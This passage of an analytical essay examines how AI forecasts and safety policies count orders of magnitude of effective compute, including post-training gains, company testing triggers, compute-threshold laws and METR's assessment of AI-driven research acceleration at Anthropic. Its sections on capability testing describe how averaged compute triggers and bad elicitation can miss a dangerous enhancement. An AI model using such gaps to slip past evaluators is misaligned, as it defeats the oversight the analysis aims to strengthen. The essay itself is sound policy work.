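Later readers simplified this to half an OOM a year from each driver. A June 2025 audit of the essay attributed that rate to each of the three drivers but gave their total as about 1 OOM a year, when the sum is 1.5. The audit's own estimate for unhobbling was 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9.

The audit relied partly on improvements in test scores. For example, it noted that reinforcement learning raised one DeepSeek model's score on a maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. But without a reference curve, nobody can convert that gain into an equivalent amount of compute.

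Critics of the essay object that its OOMs are not a real unit of measurement, because the term sometimes refers to operations, sometimes to better methods and sometimes to capability, and it isn't always clear which. They also complain that unhobbling makes the argument hard to refute. If GPT-4 fails at something a bright teenager can do, Aschenbrenner can reply that the ability is there but still hobbled. Finally, they see no reason to expect gains from prompting and scaffolding to keep growing exponentially.

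Defenders answer that each driver is defined in terms of training compute, and that unhobbling is defined by its compute-equivalent gain. They accept that the estimates are rough, but argue that something can be real and still hard to measure.

This defence works for a particular enhancement on a particular task, but it doesn't provide one number for all tasks or a reason to expect the same gain again next year. The essay's estimate works as a rough guide if post-training matters about as much as the other drivers, which is plausible. Calculating a date from 0.5 OOMs a year requires much stronger assumptions.

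### Dates for a target 5 OOMs away

Suppose that a forecaster expects a certain capability after 5 more OOMs of effective compute, and that hardware and algorithms together provide 1 OOM a year. The date depends on how the forecaster treats post-training:

| Post-training gain | Calculation | Years needed | Date if the count starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 5 ÷ 1 | 5 | January 2032 |
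| 0.5 OOMs a year | 5 ÷ 1.5 | 3.3 | May 2030 |
| 0.5 OOMs a year, a third of which overlaps with other gains | 5 ÷ 1.33 | 3.75 | October 2030 |
| A single jump of 1 OOM | (5 − 1) ÷ 1 | 4 | January 2031 |

Adding the full yearly gain moves the date 20 months earlier, but accounting for the overlap reduces that shift to 15 months. The overlap could arise if the rate of algorithmic progress was estimated from benchmark scores that already included some post-training gains.

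The difference between a yearly gain and a single jump depends on how far away the target is. If the target were 10 OOMs away, the yearly gain would save 3.3 years, while the jump would still save only one. If it were 2 OOMs away, the jump would save more time. A jump that happened before January 2027 would save nothing, because the starting point would already include it.

A 1-OOM gain also saves more time when other progress is slow. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Eli Lifland expects growth in training compute to fall from 4.5x a year to 1.55x between 2028 and 2031. If combined progress in hardware and algorithms slowed from 1 OOM a year to 0.5, a 1-OOM gain would save two years instead of one.

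Many enhancements start as one-off gains. Developers can introduce chain of thought only once, for example, but they can go on improving how models use it. Using a yearly rate means assuming developers will keep finding new enhancements or getting more out of old ones.

Reinforcement learning may be in between. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that AI progress sped up because companies began rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024. They cannot keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes most of their training compute, so he expects growth to return towards its long-run average. In the example, an extra 0.5 OOMs a year for only two years would have the same effect as a single jump of 1 OOM, and the forecaster would predict reaching the target in four years.

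### A yearly rate for an old model

In work for SaferAI in March 2024, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate a yearly rate for post-training gains. Their central figure was 1 OOM a year, twice the rate that readers attribute to Aschenbrenner. Adding 1 OOM a year from other sources gives 2 OOMs a year, which would reach the 5-OOM target in 2.5 years.

This rate, however, covers only improvements to a fixed base model. Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous an openly released or stolen model could become as people applied newer techniques to it, so they counted only techniques that cost at most 10% as much as the model's original training and increased inference compute at most a hundredfold. Their unit excludes gains from larger training runs and better base models.

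A forecast of the best future models needs a different comparison: how much better a new base model performs with the latest techniques than with last year's. This gain could be smaller than the gain for an old base model if the new one can already do some of what the techniques achieve, or larger if it makes better use of them. Lifland and colleagues recognise that this is a separate trend, and cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 benefited less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did.

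Post-training gains on a fixed model probably also have a limit. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming through post-training alone, which would limit its gain there to less than 4 OOMs. If post-training added 1 OOM a year, GPT-2 would reach that limit within four years.

Over several orders of magnitude, even the reference curve becomes hard to define. It could show what would happen if developers added chips and changed nothing else, but an old training method might then perform very badly at large scale and inflate the multiplier. If the curve allows for adjustments to the method, someone has to decide which adjustments count as new algorithms.

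A year later, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland recommends taking the estimate "very lightly" and counting post-training gains only to the extent that other estimates leave them out. He uses various measurements to estimate software progress at about 4x a year, then raises this to 6.3x to account for methods whose multipliers grow with scale, though he is highly uncertain about the size of that adjustment.

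With his estimate that training compute grows 4.5x a year, a 5-OOM target would be 4 years away before the adjustment for scale dependence and 3.4 years away after it. Adding the full SaferAI rate would cut the wait to 2 years.

### Whether the target already includes the gain

A forecast's date depends on how far away the target is and how fast progress is, and post-training can affect both. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The December 2025 model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* measures progress towards an Automated Coder in effective compute.

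The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It relates past growth in time horizons to growth in effective compute, then extends the relationship to a time horizon the forecasters consider long enough. METR's data come from finished models working as agents, so they already reflect post-training. Adding a separate allowance for ordinary post-training progress would count that progress twice.

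In an invented example, the time horizon of the best models doubles nine times over three years. Hardware and algorithms add 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year, and post-training adds another 0.5 OOM a year. Reaching the target time horizon takes 15 more doublings.

| | Post-training left out | Post-training included |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 1 OOM | 1.5 OOMs |
| Growth over the three years | 3 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
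| Doublings per OOM | 3 | 2 |
| Distance to the target | 5 OOMs | 7.5 OOMs |
| Time to the target | 5 years | 5 years |

If all the trends continue, including post-training doesn't change the date, because the faster rate and the longer distance cancel out. A forecaster who combined the distance in the first column with the rate in the second would get 3.3 years, which is 20 months too short.

Leaving out post-training can also make a forecast too early or too late. If post-training gains stopped, the remaining 7.5 OOMs would take 7.5 years at 1 OOM a year, so a forecast of 5 years would be too early. If post-training gains doubled to 1 OOM a year, the remaining OOMs would take 3.75 years, and the same forecast would be too late. Counting post-training is useful mainly when a forecaster expects its contribution to change.

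The target might instead be independent of how enhanced models perform. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, for example, based its target on the compute needed to train something like a human brain. Such a forecast could reasonably include a separate term for post-training if its estimate of algorithmic progress did not already include those gains.

Aschenbrenner measures progress against the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. That jump included one round of unhobbling, which turned a base model into a chatbot. Another jump of the same size might need another round, so unhobbling isn't simply a bonus on top of the 5 OOMs from hardware and algorithms.

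### Six OOMs in one year

Forecasts of what happens after AI automates AI research use larger numbers. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt's median forecast is that better software will provide about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company moving as fast as possible.

He defines effective compute as the increase in scale that would be needed to match a model's performance without innovation. This covers any software improvement, including post-training and changes that make models cheaper or faster to run, and he adds no separate term for post-training. Each OOM could, for example, triple the number of copies, make them 1.25 times as fast and improve their ability. Six OOMs would then mean about 700 times as many copies, each almost four times as fast and much more capable. If a company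 uses part of an OOM to run more copies, each copy's ability improves less than if the whole OOM went to ability.

Greenblatt estimates the gain in ability by comparing AI models with the spread of human performance. GPT-4, which had an estimated 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, scored about 1 standard deviation higher on several exams. The reasoning models also improved by about 1 standard deviation on competitive programming and maths from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

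He explains in a footnote that for the reasoning models he means effective compute spent on reinforcement learning. An OOM of that is different from an OOM of total training compute. If reinforcement learning took 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten would increase the total by only 9%, or 0.04 OOMs. Both comparisons suggest about 1 standard deviation per OOM, but they use different kinds of OOM.

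Greenblatt also expresses his forecast as about 5 years of ordinary AI progress at roughly 15x, or 1.2 OOMs, a year, which comes to about 6 OOMs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 1.6 OOMs a year when they include post-training. At that rate, 6 OOMs would equal 3.75 years of ordinary progress, and 5 years would equal 8 OOMs. A forecaster who changes the rate therefore has to decide whether to keep the number of OOMs or the number of years.

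The same problem affects Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. It estimates that once AI has automated AI research, AI software could improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs before reaching its limits. Forethought treats this as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute has recently grown about 10x a year. At 1.6 OOMs a year, the same improvement would equal about 4 to 10 years of progress.

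These forecasts therefore use the same unit for different things:

| Forecast | Larger training runs | Better base models | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 5 OOMs from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Included | Included | Separate, with no figure |
| Lifland and colleagues: 1 OOM a year | Left out | Left out | Included, for a fixed base model |
| Redwood Research: 6 OOMs in a year | Left out | Included | Included |
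| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*: distance to an Automated Coder | Included | Included | Included through the time horizons that set the target |

### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner's main forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is still open. He was right about the general direction of post-training. In June 2024 he expected models to learn to reason at length, use computers and work as agents, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later. Training compute has followed his trend less consistently. By mid-2025, rough estimates put recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to half an OOM below the trend, and xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an OOM above it. Post-training clearly mattered, but these results don't show how many OOMs it was worth.

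The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check. The highest score was 126 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. A forecaster who expected 1 OOM a year from hardware and algorithms would have predicted 3.5 OOMs over those three and a half years, and one who added 0.5 a year for post-training would have predicted 5.25. At about 9 ECI points per OOM, the 40-point rise equals about 4.4 OOMs, about halfway between the two predictions.

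The conversion rate is too uncertain to tell which forecaster was closer. Using the slopes of individual Llama families, the rise could be anywhere from 3.6 to 5.7 OOMs. Estimates of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also differ. One of the AI Futures model's authors put it at 4 OOMs, but the 24-point difference on the ECI converts to only 2.7 OOMs at the central rate.

Uncertainty about yearly progress can also make it hard to see how post-training affects a date. MIRI's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2x to 200x a year. With training compute growing 4.5x a year, that range alone puts a 5-OOM target 1.7 to 5.2 years away.

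Changes in other parts of a forecast can affect its date even more. With median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model moved that date to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new parameter values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments. None of these changes settled whether post-training gains can be added to pretraining effective compute.

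Since then, the forecasts have moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that real progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But that scenario depends on many assumptions about hardware, research and AI companies, so even an accurate date would not confirm its treatment of post-training.

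Kokotajlo's idea that reinforcement learning had sped up progress only temporarily is easier to test. In December 2025, he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* still puts growth at 15 ECI points a year, so there was no clear slowdown by then. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster in early 2026, which could have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Steady ECI growth therefore does not show that those gains continued.

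The AI Futures Project now shows progress on the ECI by default instead of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that effective compute requires a measure of capability anyway, because someone must decide when two models perform equally well. It also says the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability is "increasingly fraught". Despite the change, the model still converts training compute to capability by assuming that each OOM adds a fixed number of ECI points.

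The group now prefers to set the target by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. A simple version of the method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2x, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The method includes the effects of pretraining, post-training and tools without converting any of them into compute.

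Uplift is hard to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low, partly because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If uplift were 1.04x, the same calculation would give about 44 months instead of 21.

Forecasters would have to predict a combined result before seeing it to test addition. Suppose reinforcement learning is worth 1 OOM on an existing base model, and a developer then trains a new base model with ten times the compute. Addition predicts that, after the same reinforcement learning, the new model will perform like a model without reinforcement learning trained with 100 times the original compute. If the gain shrank to half an OOM on the new model, the new model would perform like one trained with only about 32 times the original compute. Published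 dates cannot distinguish these outcomes, because forecasters rarely state the two gains separately and companies rarely release the scores needed to check them.

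## Safety thresholds stated in units of compute

Developers cannot run every test for dangerous capabilities on every version of a model, so they need a signal for when to test again. Several companies have used growth in effective compute as that signal. Legislators have mostly used a fixed number of physical operations to define which models a law covers. Post-training gains are hard to account for under either kind of rule.

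### Company triggers for new tests

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, used "scaling" to mean making models more capable through either more training compute or better algorithms. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, so post-training had a separate trigger based on time instead of a multiple of effective compute.

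OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks with similar triggers:

| Framework | Growth in effective compute | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | No fixed interval, but tests before, during and after training |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | Every six months |
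| Anthropic, July 2026 | No trigger | Reports on finished models every three to six months |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both dropped their multipliers in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 revision applied to every frontier model before public release, and to agents or updates that greatly increased capability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision relied on early warning tests, which the company could run more often if progress sped up.

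Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the clearest account of how such a trigger was supposed to work. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. The 4x figure left out fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding because they come after pretraining. Anthropic counted them in calendar time because, it wrote, "we do not yet have a metric to estimate the impact".

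*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the change from three months to six, calling the new rule weaker than the original and objecting to a promise of "routine" testing with no firm deadline for a full assessment. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made its teams test often when they should have been improving the tests.

### A multiplier in the same document

Anthropic did not add post-training gains to effective compute when deciding when to test, but elsewhere in Version 2.2 it did exactly that. One of its capability thresholds concerned AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic defined this as two years of ordinary progress in one year, and estimated the ordinary rate from three factors:

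4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35x a year

Two years at that rate would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x.

The post-training factor is the informal estimate that some forecasters have borrowed. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that it has no reasoning behind it and doubts that anyone was meant to take it seriously. Still, it makes a big difference to the threshold. Without it, ordinary progress would be about 12x a year, or about 140x over two years.

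The mismatch could have made the threshold much too hard to reach. Anthropic planned to track effective compute only during pretraining for its 4x trigger. If it had compared that same measure with the 1,000x figure, AI would have had to speed up pretraining progress by a factor of 2.8, rather than 2, before the company declared a dramatic acceleration. This is because 1,000x is about 2.8 years of progress at 12x a year.

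### Laws that count operations

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

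New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same 10^26 threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own training cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act largely into line with California's law.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. As a rule of thumb in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training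 compute.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning compute can be added directly under these laws because both are measured in FLOP. The sum requires no fitted reference curve and no correction for overlap. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Including reinforcement learning matters more than it once did because it can now take a substantial share of the training budget.

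But the total is a poor measure of how much an enhancement improves a model. If the developer replaced that reinforcement learning with a fine-tuning run that used 1% as much compute as pretraining, the total would be 8.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, no matter how much the model improved. A better prompt adds nothing to the total. Generating a hundred answers and choosing the best takes a lot of inference compute, but none of it counts toward the total unless the answers become training data.

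These laws can deal with improvements in other ways. In California, for example, developers must publish a new transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The law sets no multiplier for "substantially", so the developer has to judge whether a new enhancement qualifies.

### Two enhancements under a 4x trigger

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of rule. A developer has fully tested a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It then considers two ways of fine-tuning the model, each of which would use 1% as much compute as the original training:

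- Enhancement A has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 on mathematics and no effect on biology or anything else.
- Enhancement B has a CEG of 1,000 on one dangerous laboratory-planning task and no effect on anything else.

The developer tracks progress with 50 equally weighted tests, 20 of them in mathematics, and averages the gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Enhancement A adds 1 OOM on 20 tests, for an average of 0.4 OOMs (2.5x), and Enhancement B adds 3 OOMs on one test, for an average of 0.06 OOMs (1.15x), so neither reaches 4x.

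| Rule for starting a new round of tests | Enhancement A | Enhancement B |
|---|---|---|
| Total training exceeds 10^26 operations | No | No |
| 4x effective compute, measured on the base model | No | No |
| 4x effective compute, averaged over the enhanced model's scores | No, unless mathematics has over 60% of the weight | No, unless the dangerous task has over 20% of the weight |
| 4x on any single test | Yes | Yes, if the dangerous task is among the tests |
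| Six months since the last full round | Yes, but up to six months late | Yes, but up to six months late |

The averages become more misleading if the developer also doubles its training compute and combines the gains. With enhancement A, the total is 2 × 2.5, or 5x. This triggers a full round of tests, even though the model's ability in biology has improved only as much as it would from doubling the compute. With enhancement B, the total is 2 × 1.15, or 2.3x. This triggers no tests, even though performance on the dangerous task has improved as much as it would have with 2,000 times the compute.

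If the developer lowered the trigger from 4x to 2x, enhancement A would start a round of tests even without the larger training run, because its average gain is 2.5x. Enhancement B, at 1.15x, would still not start one by itself. A trigger based on any single test would work better but cause many false alarms. With 50 tests, random variation could easily produce a fourfold gain on one, particularly where the reference curve is shallow. The developer would also need to have thought of the dangerous task in advance.

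A direct test of the dangerous task would detect enhancement B if the testers used it, and would correctly show no change from enhancement A. The developer would still need a way to decide when to test. The six-month rule is crude but useful for this because it does not require estimating how much an enhancement is worth.

### Testing with enhancements and leaving a margin

Davidson and colleagues argue that developers should test for dangerous capabilities using the best available post-training enhancements, because a test of the plain model could miss abilities that users will easily bring out. They add that developers should treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better enhancement after the model's release. Researchers had already connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, and Davidson and colleagues warn that further improvements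 of this kind could help people make weapons.

Anthropic's Version 2.2 similarly required testers to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and to test models without the safety training that might hide their abilities. Testers also had to leave room for future techniques within reach of a moderately well-funded group. Anthropic admitted that estimating the effect of those techniques was "very difficult given the state of research today".

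Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that leaves room for such techniques. One way to trigger protective measures early is to make the test easier to pass. They cite Anthropic's early practice of counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treating the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

A buffer measured in test scores has no fixed size in compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a task 50% of the time, and the developer adds safeguards at 10%. This 40-point buffer is worth 4 OOMs of compute if plain models gain 10 percentage points per OOM, but only 1 OOM if they gain 40. Enhancement B, which is worth 3 OOMs, would use up most of the larger buffer and exceed the smaller one.

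Anthropic's original policy also included a fixed multiplier, a 6x buffer, which the company removed in October 2024. We can test that buffer using Anthropic's own estimate that post-training progress is worth 3x a year, assuming the buffer was in effective compute and post-training gains could be added. Effective compute could grow by up to 4x between two rounds of tests. Three months of post-training progress would raise that to 5.3x (4 × 3^0.25), just inside the buffer, and six months would raise it to 6.9x (4 × 3^0.5), outside the buffer.

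Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in the same revision that lengthened the interval from three months to six. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. That seems right, because the multipliers vary so widely between tasks. A 6x buffer would be more than enough for a technique that doesn't improve performance on the dangerous task, but far too small for one with a CEG of 1,000.

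Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller buffer if they keep monitoring how people use a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor its inputs and outputs, restrict risky features or cut off access. It loses these options once it releases the model's parameters or someone steals them. For an openly released model, the buffer therefore has to cover enhancements that other people may invent years later.

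### The case for counting compute

A great advantage of compute thresholds over direct tests is that they can be applied before a training run starts, because the developer already knows roughly how many operations the run will take. A government can therefore require security measures or advance notice while there is still time to prepare. Direct tests require at least part of the model to exist, and by then someone could already have stolen it.

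Training compute is also easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and it is fairly hard to manipulate. A careless or dishonest tester can get a low score on a capability test by prompting the model badly, but nobody can train a frontier model without a very large number of chips. Davidson and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford those chips, so a government that monitored access to them could identify the largest training runs. Smaller companies would avoid most of the burden.

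A government that relies on a compute threshold would not notice a cheap post-training enhancement. The training compute for GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, but the compute for fine-tuning a model can cost less than 0.01% as much as its pretraining. At that rate, fine-tuning GPT-4 would have cost less than $5,000. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as pretraining methods improve.

Effective compute was meant to keep thresholds from becoming outdated, but it is harder to measure and verify than a raw count of compute. To know whether effective compute has risen fourfold, a developer must test the model, choose how to weight the tests and compare the results with a reference curve. An outsider can't check the answer by counting chips. The process takes much of the work of testing directly for a dangerous ability, but produces an average that may hide that ability.

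Anthropic's scheme made more sense as an early warning during pretraining. Automated tests could run while training continued, and if the unfinished model performed as well as one that already needed stronger security, the company would pause until that security was ready. The trigger only had to be quick to calculate and roughly right. It could leave out post-training because a full assessment with fine-tuning and scaffolding would follow.

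Direct testing measures the ability that people are worried about, so it would reveal that enhancement B was dangerous even though the model's average score had barely moved. But good tests take months to develop and work only for dangers that someone has anticipated. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

A rule can use both approaches because they have different strengths. A count of operations can determine which developers must run tests and when they must start preparing. Direct tests, repeated at fixed intervals with the best available enhancements, can then determine which safeguards a model needs. This avoids having to decide how many orders of magnitude of compute a post-training enhancement is worth.

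### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer uses effective compute to trigger tests. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, with extra updates when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

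The idea of effective compute remains in an example. Anthropic still has a threshold for the automation of AI research, which it can reach in either of two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that the company observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the acceleration and that the trend will lead to even more.

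Anthropic illustrates "twice" with a hypothetical ordinary rate of progress of 9x a year, made up of 3x in compute and 3x in algorithmic efficiency. Double that rate would be 81x a year, not 18x. The example leaves out post-training. Adding 3x a year for it would change the figures to 27x and 729x, but not the definition of doubling. The new threshold avoids the mistake possible under Version 2.2, as long as Anthropic measures the old and new rates in the same way.

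In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's report expressed less certainty and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

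METR also carried out a broader investigation at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it measured progress in points on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than in FLOP or effective compute. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

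With an index of finished models, there is no need to add post-training gains separately, because the scores already reflect them in both periods. But the "twice as fast" result still depends on how the index was built. Anthropic built the AECI mostly from its own internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the institute. The result also depends on equal steps on the scale representing equal progress, which the essay *General capability* disputes.

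Suppose scores on such an index rose by 14 points a year and later by 28. If an OOM of effective compute is always worth 9 points, effective compute grew by 1.6 OOMs a year and then by 3.1, so its growth rate also doubled, as it would for any other constant value. But if better methods have raised the value of an OOM from 9 points to 12, the later growth is only 2.3 OOMs a year. The pace of progress would then have doubled on the index but risen by only 50% in effective compute, so the company could meet the threshold in one unit but not the other.

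Outsiders have little chance to check such questions using METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where post-training has usually helped most, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

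Anthropic wrote in a filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

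The cause of the acceleration is still in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling only the labour, for example by giving researchers better AI assistants, speeds up progress by about 46%. To double the rate of progress, the company would also have to double its R&D compute. Once Tadepalli allows for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He thinks this strengthens the case for rules that limit R&D compute. Per-model thresholds miss most of that compute because it goes into experiments rather than into training the finished model.
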